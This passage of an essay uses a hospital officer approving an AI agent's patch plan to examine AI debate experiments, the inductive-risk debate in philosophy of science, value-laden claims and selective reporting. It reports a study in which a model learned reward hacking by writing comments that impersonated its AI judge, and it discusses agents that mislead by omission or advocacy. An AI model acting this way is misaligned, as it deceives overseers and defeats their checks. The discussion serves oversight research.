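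The 3% chance of a breach at the weekend is a forecast of something that hasn't happened yet. A debate could show the officer that the agent misread a table of past attacks, or forgot a firewall, and the corrected forecast would deserve more trust. But she can't look up the 3% itself as she could an appointment. Irving and colleagues' method for debating a long simulation doesn't help her check it either, because it works only when each step has one fixed result, and attackers don't behave that way. Debate makes large and complicated claims checkable by breaking them into small checkable ones, but it can't make a claim checkable if no observation settles it, as in Weinberg's example of the mice.

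### Do people judge better after a debate?

Early studies with short debates about long reading passages found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. Later studies found gains when the debaters could see a passage that the judge couldn't, and weaker or mixed results when everyone had the same information.

Two recent studies are closer to the officer's position, because the judges were ordinary people with their own opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. The judges were 68 Americans recruited from 650 candidates. Half the judges had mainstream views about the disease and half had sceptical ones. Each judge rated a claim true or false, questioned AI advisers over three rounds, and rated it again. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o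 argued opposite sides. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for an assigned answer that was right about half the time. Each condition had 448 sessions.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
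| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Among sceptical judges, the final difference between the two methods was small enough to be chance. The researchers also measured how well confidence matched accuracy, using the Brier score, where lower is better and always saying "50% sure" scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so people would have scored better by always saying "50% sure".

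An approval request resembles consultancy more than debate, since one agent is arguing for its own plan. In the 140 consultancy sessions where the consultant was wrong and the judge started out right, the judge still had the right answer at the end only 49.3% of the time. An officer who checks a plan by asking the agent follow-up questions may be worse off than one who doesn't ask.

Rahman and colleagues tested climate claims too, but only with AI judges, so their study doesn't show how people would judge climate debates. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer sharply lowered the judges' accuracy. Debate gave steadier results, though speaking order affected one of the judges.

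The other study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used pairs of statements written for the study about ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. One pair concerned whether the American government in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or paid for research and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and an online participant picked the one they thought was true before and after reading the debate. Each participant judged only one debate.

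Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) before the debate to 57.6% (53 people) after it, a statistically significant gain (p = .028). Nineteen people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it, so the result depends on only 23 people changing their minds. With a sample this small, the final 57.6% is also compatible with judges doing no better than chance. The judges began below 50%, probably because the researchers made the false statements plausible. Reading a debate brought them up to somewhere around or above chance, which is encouraging but well short of reliable oversight.

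Consultancy again failed to improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8% among 80 people, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. A third group of 89 people read a debate, then answered a question on a related topic, and 58.4% answered correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over, although the result wasn't significantly better than guessing.

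When the researchers pooled the debate judges with those from their group experiments and kept only the people who were at least 85% confident afterwards, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%. Only about 28% of the judgments met that threshold. A hospital could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else, but a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Anyone replacing the human judge with a cheap model should test that model first.

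### Debate as a source of reward labels

Developers often train a model by having a judge, either a person or another model, mark its answers as good or bad. These marks are called reward labels. A judge weaker than the model will approve some wrong answers, and the model will learn to produce more of them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic improves a weaker model's judgments of a stronger model's work. The stronger model attempted 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles, the critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The researchers could check each answer automatically, so they knew when the judge was mistaken. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognizes right answers and how well it recognizes wrong ones, so a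 judge that approves everything scores poorly.

Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of models and did nothing in the other two. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges who had been checking the work themselves checked much less after the critic weighed in, summarizing the disagreement instead. Five pairings can't establish a general rule, as the authors acknowledge, but before a hospital adds a second AI to criticize the first, it would be sensible to test whether the critic spots errors better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Nearly all the improvement came from one good critique, and rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

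Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and trained a model on such labels. They were concerned about reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well with its judge instead of doing the task. The Google DeepMind team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They kept the correct answers out of training and used them to measure the results.

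Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the answers got worse. The model learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. When a critic was trained alongside the model, the judge stayed about as accurate as before, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The gain in peak accuracy is modest, but the model also kept its accuracy as training continued, which matters when nobody has an answer key for deciding when to stop.

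In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, which the judge found convincing, and it won nearly every time. The team solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which left less room to explain a subtle mistake.

### When there is no right answer

All of these experiments compare the judge's verdict with a known correct answer. There may be no such answer for the officer's last decision, which is how many exposed records count as much as one delayed appointment.

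Few studies have tried debate on such questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four AI models each question five times and treated the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, leaving 145.

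Before some debates, models read a description of a judge whose views clashed with their own, then chose which side to defend. They often switched to the described judge's side, but rarely abandoned their earlier answer when they read no description. The real judge, another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never received the description and was told to be objective.

The researchers also made the models argue both sides. All four won more often when they defended their own earlier answers. But another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments without seeing the debates and rated those against a model's earlier answers as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues take the higher win rates as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

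That reading is open to doubt. The judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever debater argued for it. If AI models tend to share moral leanings, a debater arguing for its own view was often arguing for the judge's view too, and would win more often for that reason. Even if sincere arguments are more persuasive, a sincere argument for putting privacy first doesn't show that privacy should come first, because a system with the opposite view could be equally sincere. The study had no human judges, and the authors say they couldn't measure the judge's accuracy.

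Kenton and colleagues list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks for which methods like debate are most needed. They also warn that such tasks may differ from mathematics, because a weak AI judge with no objective truth to rely on may find it much harder to tell flattering or merely plausible arguments from sound ones. Their experiment did not test this, because it used only problems with correct answers.

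If two AI systems debated whether to patch tonight, part of the debate would be about facts, and that part could be very useful. One system might reveal that 30 of the 200 appointments are for chemotherapy, and the officer could look that up. But officers who agree on the facts may still vote for different plans because they weigh them differently, and nobody can mark any of them wrong. The verdict records which plan this officer preferred after hearing these arguments. It is a decision if the hospital has given her the authority to choose, but only an opinion if it comes from a paid stranger or a smaller AI model.

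This difference is hard to see in the vacation example because the judge is also the traveller. In Irving and Askell's version, one system says that Bali is too hot and the other answers, "You prefer too hot to too cold." The judge is well placed to check that claim because it is about her. If she wants to go where she will be happiest, her own preferences determine the right answer, so the debate can reach a wrong one. But the officer's preferences don't determine the right answer for the patients whose appointments she delays.

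Some tests still work when a question has no right answer. Carro and colleagues found in the same 2025 study that when one debater spoke after the other in each round, the second speaker won far more often than chance in nearly every match-up. If an officer's choice changes when the speaking order is reversed, her judgment is unreliable, whatever the best weight is. If it stays the same, that shows only that the order didn't decide it, not that her weight is correct. In their 2026 paper, Carro and colleagues avoided subjective questions because debate might change what judges believe without improving their judgment.

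Irving and Askell aim for the answer that people would give if they had unlimited knowledge and time and were free of their biases. They expect that people and cultures would still disagree about which actions are good. For such questions, they suggest that an AI could choose an action that is reasonable on every view, or do nothing and leave people to deliberate further. They believe that doing nothing is usually a safe fallback in the long run, though they admit that a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve one way or the other. The hospital's case falls between the two. It can do nothing tonight, but that is Plan B, which carries a 3% chance of a breach.

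## Do factual claims already contain value judgments?

A single sentence in the agent's request can mix a factual claim with a value judgment, which makes it harder for the officer to check the facts and decide the rest herself. Suppose the agent writes, "The plan is safe." The officer can check part of this claim. But before writing it, the agent had to decide how sure it needed to be, what to count as safe, and which effects of the plan to examine. If any of those decisions depended on a view about what matters most, an officer who confirms the sentence may accept that view without noticing.

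### How sure is sure enough?

The wording of the claim "The patch won't crash the emergency department's computers" is fairly clear. Trials on a spare server can support the claim but can't prove it, so anyone who asserts it must decide that the evidence is strong enough.

By the 1950s, some philosophers already held that science involves values. They argued that people must value knowledge to have a science at all, that scientists pick the problems they care about, and that scientists have prejudices like everyone else. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, found these arguments weak. Choosing a problem comes before the research on it, and prejudice is a fault that a good scientist tries to remove. His own argument applies even to a perfect scientist:

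1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

Rudner argues that people would want very strong evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but would accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this reasoning the argument from inductive risk. It is an argument against the value-free ideal, which holds that social and ethical values may guide which topics scientists study and how results are used, but not what scientists conclude from the evidence.

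Rudner gave no formula for the threshold, but we can derive one from the expected losses used to find the break-even weight. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *A* the loss from accepting it when it is false, and *R* the loss from rejecting it when it is true. Assume that correct verdicts cause no loss.

- Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*.
- Rejecting has an expected cost of *p* × *R*.

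Accepting is the better choice when (1 − *p*) × *A* is less than *p* × *R*. Adding *p* × *A* to both sides and dividing by *A* + *R* gives the rule:

Accept when *p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

If a crash would be 99 times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold is 99/100, or 99%. Suppose the trials make it 97% probable that the patch won't crash anything:

| How bad wrong acceptance is, compared with wrong rejection | Threshold | Verdict at 97% |
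|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | Accept |
| 19 times as bad | 95% | Accept |
| 99 times as bad | 99% | Reject |
| 999 times as bad | 99.9% | Reject |

Two agents could therefore run the same trials, agree on the 97%, and show the officer opposite sentences. The sentence changes at a ratio of about 32 (97 divided by 3), which is another form of break-even weight. Developers who set the score at which an AI guardrail blocks a request also choose such a ratio, whether or not they write it down.

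The threshold can be very low. If missing an intruder is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, an officer following the rule treats "There is an intruder in the network" as true once its probability passes 1%. To "accept" the claim here means to act as if it were true, which she can do without believing it.

Dressel's *Inductive risk* gives a more general rule that also accounts for the consequences of correct verdicts. It uses the value of four outcomes: accepting a truth, accepting an error, missing a truth and averting an error.

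Threshold = (averted error − error) / [(averted error − error) + (truth − missed truth)]

A threshold based only on how bad the mistakes are can be too strict. If a crash is worth −99, a needless delay −1, and the other two outcomes 0, the threshold is 99%, as before. If a successful patch is instead worth +10 because it closes the flaw early, the threshold falls to 99/110, or 90%, and the 97% is enough.

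### Reporting a probability instead of a verdict

The agent could instead report the 97% and leave the verdict to the officer. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, proposed this for science in general. He agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all.

His main argument is that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions. Suppose a test makes it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but too low for a doctor inoculating children. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, her verdict will be wrong for one of them. If she uses the strictest threshold, the vet throws away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If she reports the probability instead, each can weigh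 it against the consequences of his own decision.

Jeffrey also compares betting with skating. A person can be 80% sure that the ice will hold, but she can't arrange to fall in only part way. The officer likewise has to either approve the patch or refuse it, but the agent's report doesn't have to be all or nothing.

A report can even state the break-even point. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* describes an example from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, in which seismologists think it 95% likely that no major earthquake will strike in the next few days. They tell residents to leave home if the residents think staying through an earthquake is at least 20 times as bad as leaving for nothing. The rule above gives 19 (95 divided by 5), but 20 is right if leaving costs the same whether or not the earthquake comes. Schurz has in mind the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, after which an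 Italian court convicted members of an expert panel over their reassurances to the public. An appeal court later overturned most of the convictions.

Rudner had anticipated the remedy. He wrote that determining that the probability is 97% is just accepting the hypothesis that it is 97%, and accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment. If the scientist says instead that she is 90% sure of the 97%, she has accepted the 90%, and so on without end. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. He counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view and admitted that such difficulties "may be fatal" to it, but he didn't think they could save Rudner's view.

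Jeffrey has the stronger position on the regress as Rudner stated it. A person can be 97% confident that the patch will work without accepting a statement about their own confidence. The regress also tends to stop in practice. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* follows it through an invented experiment in which liver cancer develops in 25 of 100 rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and in 15 of 100 rats not given it. If dioxin had no effect, a gap at least that large would turn up about 4% of the time. That figure depends on assumptions about how such results vary, which in turn depend on whether the pathologists read the tissue samples correctly. Researchers can put rough odds on the assumptions and on the readings, and stop there.

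But the agent also has to decide when to stop running trials. If ten minutes of trials gave a figure of 97%, another hour might move it to 99% or to 90%. How long to continue depends on how bad a mistake would be, so Rudner is right that the consequences of error bear on a report of probabilities. They affect how much work the agent puts into the estimate, though, and needn't affect what it finds.

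### Believing without acting

Isaac Levi, another American philosopher, thought that Rudner had confused deciding what to believe with deciding what to do. The consequences of a mistake matter when a doctor gives children a vaccine, but Levi argued that a scientist who only wants the truth can ignore them. In his view, she must not prefer that one hypothesis be true or treat one error as more serious than another.

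A stricter test gives fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, so the requirement about errors seems impossible to meet. According to *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Levi answers that a scientist who finds no clear effect should suspend judgment instead of concluding that there is none. Missing an effect then doesn't count as an error, and the strictness of her test shows only how cautious she is in looking for the truth.

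The same paper uses the Higgs boson as an example. Before announcing its discovery in 2012, physicists required a signal so strong that chance alone would produce one like it about once in 3.5 million tries. They did so because journals expected that standard, they had searched in many places where a fluke could appear, and a false discovery would have misdirected later research. None of these reasons concerns the welfare of people outside physics. Yet Douglas, in *Values in Science*, explains similar thresholds by inductive risk. Particle physics has few practical uses, so waiting for more evidence harms almost nobody, and physicists can be strict. The high threshold fits both accounts, so it does little to decide between them.

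Levi's distinction is sound and may protect much pure research from Rudner's argument. But it does little to help the officer, who asked for the forecast in order to act on it. For her, suspending judgment means choosing Plan B in practice, so it isn't neutral either.

### Hedging until little doubt is left

Gregor Betz, a German philosopher, defended the value-free ideal in 2013 by arguing that scientists can hedge. They can give a range, state what a conclusion depends on, or say that something is possible instead of probable. If they hedge enough, their claims become so certain that nobody needs to consider the consequences of being wrong.

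The agent could give a range instead of its 3% estimate. In the earlier calculation, an officer who counts a delayed appointment as 5 exposed records should patch tonight if the chance of a breach while waiting is above 1.5%. One who counts it as 20 should patch if the chance is above 4.5%. If the agent is nearly certain that the chance is between 2% and 4%, the first officer patches, the second waits, and neither needs a more exact figure. But if it can be nearly certain only that the chance is between 1% and 6%, neither officer can decide. They need a narrower range, and whoever supplies it takes a bigger risk of being wrong.

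Betz's defence therefore works when a range wide enough to be safe is also narrow enough to be useful. Dressel makes a similar point about climate science. Nobody seriously doubts that changes in the energy reaching and leaving the Earth affect the climate, but the way a particular model represents clouds is uncertain in a way that matters. Scientists often can't avoid that kind of uncertainty without giving up informative results. How often hedging succeeds varies between decisions, so Betz has shown that Rudner's conclusion isn't always true, but not that scientists can always give value-free advice.

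Betz made this defence because, he argued, if scientific findings were full of moral assumptions, people who relied on them would lose some of their freedom to live by their own values. Approval raises the same concern, because an officer who is told "The patch is safe" is also relying on somebody's view of how bad a crash would be, and she can't replace that view with her own unless she can see it.

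### Which role may values play?

Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument nearly fifty years after he made it, and proposed a replacement for the value-free ideal. She distinguishes two roles that values can play. In a direct role, a value is itself a reason for a choice, as when a scientist rejects a method because it would make animals suffer. Douglas accepts this when scientists choose topics and methods. In an indirect role, values help scientists judge how much the remaining uncertainty matters, and so whether the evidence is sufficient. When scientists interpret evidence, she allows social and ethical values only the indirect role, because otherwise wanting a result would count as a reason to believe it.

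If the agent calls the patch harmless because the hospital wants the work done tonight, it has substituted a value for evidence. Running three more trials because a crash would be dangerous is different, since the value then affects only how much evidence the agent collects.

Douglas thinks values have a proper place even before anyone calculates a probability. She discusses three sets of readings, made over twelve years, of liver slides from rats that had received dioxin for two years. Toxicologists disagreed about some of the slides, and repeating the study to get clearer samples would have cost millions of dollars. Douglas argues that a toxicologist who has to classify a borderline slide may ask which mistake would be worse.

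*How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* suggests setting bounds instead, by counting every borderline slide as cancer and then counting none of them. Suppose 5 of the 25 cancers among the invented dioxin rats were borderline. Counting them gives the earlier figure of about 4%, and leaving them out raises it to about 18%. A reader who sees both figures knows how much depends on the borderline slides, and the toxicologist hasn't had to choose for her. When there are only a few such judgments, this seems better than Douglas's approach. But an AI forecast of a breach might involve hundreds, and showing every combination would overwhelm the officer.

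Critics such as Kevin Elliott doubt that anyone can tell which role a value has played, since people often don't know their own reasons. Douglas replies that patterns are informative, because if a scientist's values play only an indirect role, her conclusion should change as new evidence removes the doubt. The officer can test an AI agent more directly by giving it the same trial results twice, in separate sessions, and changing only how bad she says a crash would be. The verdict "safe enough to patch" may properly change, but the 97% should not. If it drops, the agent has let the severity of a crash affect its estimate of how likely one is.

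Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject even the indirect role of social values. They point out that a statistical threshold settles only whether the data show a real difference. Scientists accept a larger claim, such as that smoking causes cancer, after many kinds of tests have ruled out other explanations. This process is fallible, but Uygun Tunç and Tunç see no reason to think that social values would make it more reliable. They expect values to make it less reliable, because scientists have shared ways to resolve disputes about evidence but not disputes about social values. Their argument is strong for a research field, which can keep testing for decades, but weaker for someone who must act tonight. They also treat enough evidence for science and enough evidence for action as separate questions.

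Dressel's analysis shows that the two sides often talk past each other because they don't separate the claim that scientists can't avoid using social values from the claim that they should use them. Dressel imagines an ideal scientist who gives no weight to consequences outside science. She can still set a threshold, so social values are avoidable. Nor does she endorse the harm she ignores, just as a funding agency may ignore how a rejection affects an applicant's career without wishing to damage it. But Dressel thinks she should consider outside consequences in some cases. An agent advising a hospital would plainly be doing its job badly if it ignored patients.

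Brian MacGillivray took up the dispute as it applies to risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how serious various harms are. He wanted analysts to keep values out of their inferences. He thought it better for them to run several models, vary the assumptions, and pass the results to a decision analysis that states the values openly than to rely on their untrained intuitions about errors. He also asked what authority scientists have to decide which social consequences are preferable.

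Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply that someone must still choose which models to run, how many, and which data to count as evidence, and no formal method makes all of those choices. Analysts must also balance being informative against being reliable, because saying more risks more mistakes. The values that guide these choices could come from elected officials, an agency's legal mandate, or the people the decision affects, not only from the scientists.

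Hicks and colleagues are right that formal methods leave choices open, but they move too quickly from an open choice to a value judgment. In their view, an analyst who makes such a choice appeals to a set of values or at least aligns herself with one. However, a choice can align with a set of values without appealing to it. If the agent picks one of two breach models at random, it has not judged that privacy matters more, even if that model happens to favour patching. The choice still affects people, which is a good reason to disclose it. MacGillivray's answer to the practical question is better, since an officer who sees what both models predict can do more than one who sees only the agent's pick.

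### Words that describe and judge

Even a claim that everyone is certain of can contain a value judgment. If nobody doubts the original figures, in which Plan A delays appointments and Plan B has the higher risk of a breach, calling either plan "safer" still requires judging how much the delays matter compared with the risk of a breach.

| What "safer" means | Safer plan |
|---|---|
| Fewer delayed appointments | Plan B |
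| Fewer expected exposures of records | Plan A |
| Lower total harm, with one delay counting as 5 exposures | Plan A |
| Lower total harm, with one delay counting as 20 exposures | Plan B |

Under any one of these definitions, "Plan A is safer" is a factual claim that the officer could check with a calculator, but whoever chose the definition determined the answer she would get.

Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls such statements mixed claims. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. (A prudential judgment is about what is good for a person.) One of her examples is the claim that long commutes go with lower well-being. Researchers can test it with surveys, but only once they have decided what well-being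 is. Some psychologists treat it as a favourable balance of good feelings over bad, others as satisfaction with one's life overall, and others as functioning well, with competence, close relationships and a sense of meaning. A commuter could do well by one standard and badly by another.

This problem is separate from inductive risk. Even if scientists ignored the consequences of error, a claim about well-being would still rest on a view about what is good for people. Alexandrova adds that a researcher can take on such a view without thinking about it, by using the measure that the founders of her field chose. An agent that ranks plans by the hospital's existing "patient harm score" would likewise take on the value judgments of whoever designed it.

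The philosopher Ernest Nagel believed that scientists could keep factual claims separate from value judgments. In *The Structure of Science* (1961) he distinguished appraising something against an ideal one endorses from estimating how far it shows the features of that ideal. A doctor can estimate how anaemic a patient is by counting his red blood cells, without judging whether anaemia is bad for him. In the same way, an agent could report how far Plan A meets the hospital's definition of "safe" without judging whether that definition is a good one.

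Words like "cruel", "courageous" and "kind" both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call them thick concepts, an expression that comes from Bernard Williams, while "good" and "right" are thin by comparison. The British philosopher R. M. Hare proposed splitting thick concepts into a description and an evaluation. On this view, to call a soldier courageous is to say that he disregarded his own safety to protect others, and also to commend him for it. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam denied that all thick concepts divide this neatly.

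Putnam argued that "causing great suffering" doesn't capture the descriptive part of what "cruel" means. Surgeons caused great suffering before anaesthetics and weren't usually cruel, and someone who deliberately corrupts a gifted young person to stop him from fulfilling his talent may be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. On this argument, a person with no sense of why cruelty matters couldn't tell which new cases the word fits.

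Defenders of the fact-value split can reply that a pattern may exist even if no short definition captures it. An anthropologist can learn to predict which acts a community will call blasphemous without disapproving of any of them, and her predictions are factual claims. This reply has force, but her skill doesn't give us a neutral phrase to replace the word. Putnam's examples remain good evidence that no neutral phrase can replace a thick word in every case.

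The officer needs to know what the agent relied on when it called this plan safe, not a phrase that fits every case. The agent can give her a short list: no crash in forty trials, a 0.5% chance of a breach, 200 delays. Some of the items will contain smaller judgments, such as whether an appointment is delayed if it starts twenty minutes late, or whether a record is exposed if an intruder could have opened it but didn't. These are easier to settle than "safe", because the officer can ask for the count under each definition and see whether her choice changes.

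Replacing a value-laden word with a technical definition can still lose some of its meaning. In 3:16's interview *On the Science of Wellbeing*, a philosopher considers the suggestion that scientists remove the value from "wellbeing" by defining it technically, and replies that such concepts need their vagueness and their normative side to mean anything to people. "Safe" is useful partly because it is open-ended. A nurse who says that a plan doesn't feel safe may have noticed a danger that nobody had listed.

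Alexandrova would therefore keep mixed claims in science and regulate them. Her rules are to uncover the value judgments behind a measure, check whether the claim survives disagreement about them, and consult the people concerned. The second rule is especially useful here. "Plan A is safer than Plan B" fails it, as the table shows. "Plan C is at least as safe as either alternative" passes, because moving the appointments to another site before patching is at least as safe under all four definitions. The officer can therefore accept that claim without choosing a definition.

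### Leaving things out

A report can also favour one side even when every claim in it is plain, well supported and true. Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, gives the example of a demonstration with 10,000 people, 100 of whom riot. A reporter describes the rioters at length and barely mentions anyone else. Each sentence is true, but readers conclude that the demonstration was fairly violent. Hoyningen-Huene thinks a report is objective when it is free of distortions that come from the reporter, and that this requires a fair selection of facts as well as true statements.

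He is less worried about inductive risk, arguing that it raises the standard of evidence and so doesn't endanger objectivity. That fits the toxic drug but not every case. As Douglas points out, people may reasonably accept weaker evidence for a new treatment when a disease is deadly and otherwise untreatable. But his demonstration shows a danger that no evidence threshold can catch.

Suppose the agent recommends Plan C and writes:

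- Plan C delays no appointments.
- It leaves a 0.5% chance of a breach, compared with 3% if the hospital waits.
- The other site has enough rooms.

The officer checks what she can and finds no mistakes, but she doesn't learn that 40 nurses at the other site would each have to work six hours of overtime. Plan C prevents 200 more delays than Plan A but requires 240 more hours of overtime, or 1.2 hours per delay prevented. An officer who would accept two hours of a nurse's overtime to prevent a delay still chooses Plan C, while one who would accept only half an hour chooses Plan A.

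If the report leaves out the overtime, both of them choose Plan C, as they would if they thought the nurses' time didn't matter. Omitting an outcome has the same effect on the calculation as giving it a weight of zero, unless the officer knows about it or asks. This is true whether the omission comes from a judgment that nurses don't count or from a template with no box for overtime.

The agent can't solve the problem by reporting everything. The patch will also affect the servers' electricity use and how long a corridor light stays on, and an officer who had to read about every effect would miss the ones that matter. A workable standard is to report an outcome if a reasonable officer might give it a weight that would change the choice. The overtime easily meets this standard, while the corridor light doesn't. The agent still has to judge which weights are reasonable, but that is much easier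 than choosing the right one.

Checking sentences one at a time will never reveal an omission. Someone has to ask what else the plan would change, and the people it would burden are the most likely to know. A nurse at the other site would have mentioned the overtime at once, and an opposing AI in a debate might have too. Experiments on framing have found that the order and wording of the facts that are included can also sway a reader.

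### What entanglement proves

Some philosophers draw a radical conclusion from cases like these. They argue that if values affect thresholds, definitions and selection, the officer may have no facts to check that are separate from somebody's values. Rudner thought his own conclusion also followed from the work of W. V. Quine, who held that observation reports and the most abstract principles of physics differ only in degree. Quine would call the choice of a basic scientific framework a matter of convenience only if the same was true of every scientific hypothesis.

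Even if Quine is right, a choice made for convenience needn't be a choice about whose interests matter. Physicists may prefer one set of equations because it is simpler to use, but that preference doesn't help the officer weigh privacy against prompt treatment. Critics of the value-free ideal do have evidence that the two kinds of choice can mix. Douglas reports that the philosopher Phyllis Rooney found religious and cultural values shaping supposedly neutral standards in the history of physics. But Rooney had to distinguish religious reasons for accepting a theory from empirical ones to recognize that influence.

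Rudner's argument relies on a similar separation. He shows that a threshold depends on the costs of error by holding the probability constant while the costs change. In the table, the probability is 97% in every row, but the verdict changes with the costs. If nobody could distinguish the probability from the costs, Rudner couldn't have shown that the verdict depends on both.

Putnam accepted that distinguishing ethical judgments from other judgments can be useful in some contexts, but he rejected a dichotomy in which every meaningful statement falls on one side or the other. The evidence about thresholds and thick words supports him. It also counts against running an approval process by labelling each sentence "fact" or "value" and sending the two kinds to different reviewers.

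The officer can still ask whether the agent would have to change a sentence if the evidence stayed the same but the hospital came to care more about privacy. The agent could keep "200 appointments are booked tonight", but it might have to change "The plan is safe", in which case it should state the probability, the threshold and the meaning of "safe" that it used. This doesn't remove every value judgment, since somebody still decided how long to run the trials and which outcomes to mention, but it lets her see the judgments that could change her decision.

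Entanglement also affects the argument from Hume, which assumed that everything the officer has checked is a factual claim. On a real approval screen, this may be false. The step from "the plan is safe" to "the hospital may go ahead" looks natural because "safe" often already means that the remaining risk is acceptable. When it does, an officer who verifies that the plan is safe is also accepting the weight somebody gave that risk, so facts alone haven't settled the trade-off.

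## Can one party supply the facts and another the values?

A hospital could try to spare its security officer this sorting by having one group establish what each plan is likely to do and another decide which outcomes matter more. Simon's legislature and its expert staff divide the work roughly this way. Reformers have since designed stricter versions, and some AI researchers now propose giving the factual work to a machine.

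### A court for scientific facts

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, thought that scientists who advised governments often mixed their findings with their politics. In 1967 he proposed an institution that would judge scientific questions only. In 1976 a presidential task force that he chaired published a plan for testing a "science court":

1. A case manager for each side drafts statements of fact.
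2. The other side accepts or challenges each statement.
3. The case managers argue over the challenged statements before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields who have no stake in the dispute.
4. The panel publishes its findings on the facts and recommends no policy.

In a dispute over a food dye, the judges might find that it causes tumours in rats at a certain dose. Elected officials would still decide whether to ban the dye. The procedure resembles AI debate, except that people argue both sides.

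No government has ever run a full science court. Minnesota came closest in the late 1970s, when Governor Rudy Perpich offered one on the health and safety effects of a high-voltage power line that farmers were fighting. The two sides never agreed on terms. Many farmers also questioned whether anyone needed the line and why it should cross their land, and a panel on health and safety would not have addressed those questions.

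Somebody has to choose which questions go to the judges. A panel could answer every question correctly and still steer the decision if its published findings covered only one side's concerns. The hospital's officer had the same problem when nobody told her about the nurses' overtime.

### Risk assessors and risk managers

The division lasted longer inside regulatory agencies. In the early 1980s some critics wanted to take the scientific assessment of chemicals away from the agencies that regulated them, fearing that regulators bent the science to fit decisions they had already made. The US National Research Council, which advises the federal government, responded in 1983 with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The report distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment is the work of finding out whether a substance causes harm, how the harm grows with the dose,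 how much of the substance people are exposed to, and how large the resulting risk is. Risk management is officials' choice of what to do, given costs, law and politics. The council wanted agencies to keep the two distinct in their thinking, but advised against moving them into separate organizations.

The council also recognized that policy judgments enter on the scientific side of this line. An assessor reaches dozens of points where the evidence doesn't say which assumption to use. Suppose, in an invented case, that a chemical gives 10% of rats cancer at a dose a thousand times higher than the one people receive, and that a million people are exposed:

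| Assumption about low doses | Predicted cancers among a million people |
|---|---|
| Risk falls in proportion to the dose | 100 |
| Risk falls with the square of the dose | 0.1 |
| Doses this low are harmless | 0 |

If the experiments can't distinguish these assumptions, an assessor who picks the first accepts some needless bans to avoid missing a real danger. The council called such choices "risk assessment policy" and recommended that agencies write guidelines for them in advance. Written guidelines let people argue about the choice, but the manager who receives "100 cancers" still has to know that the number depends on a guideline.

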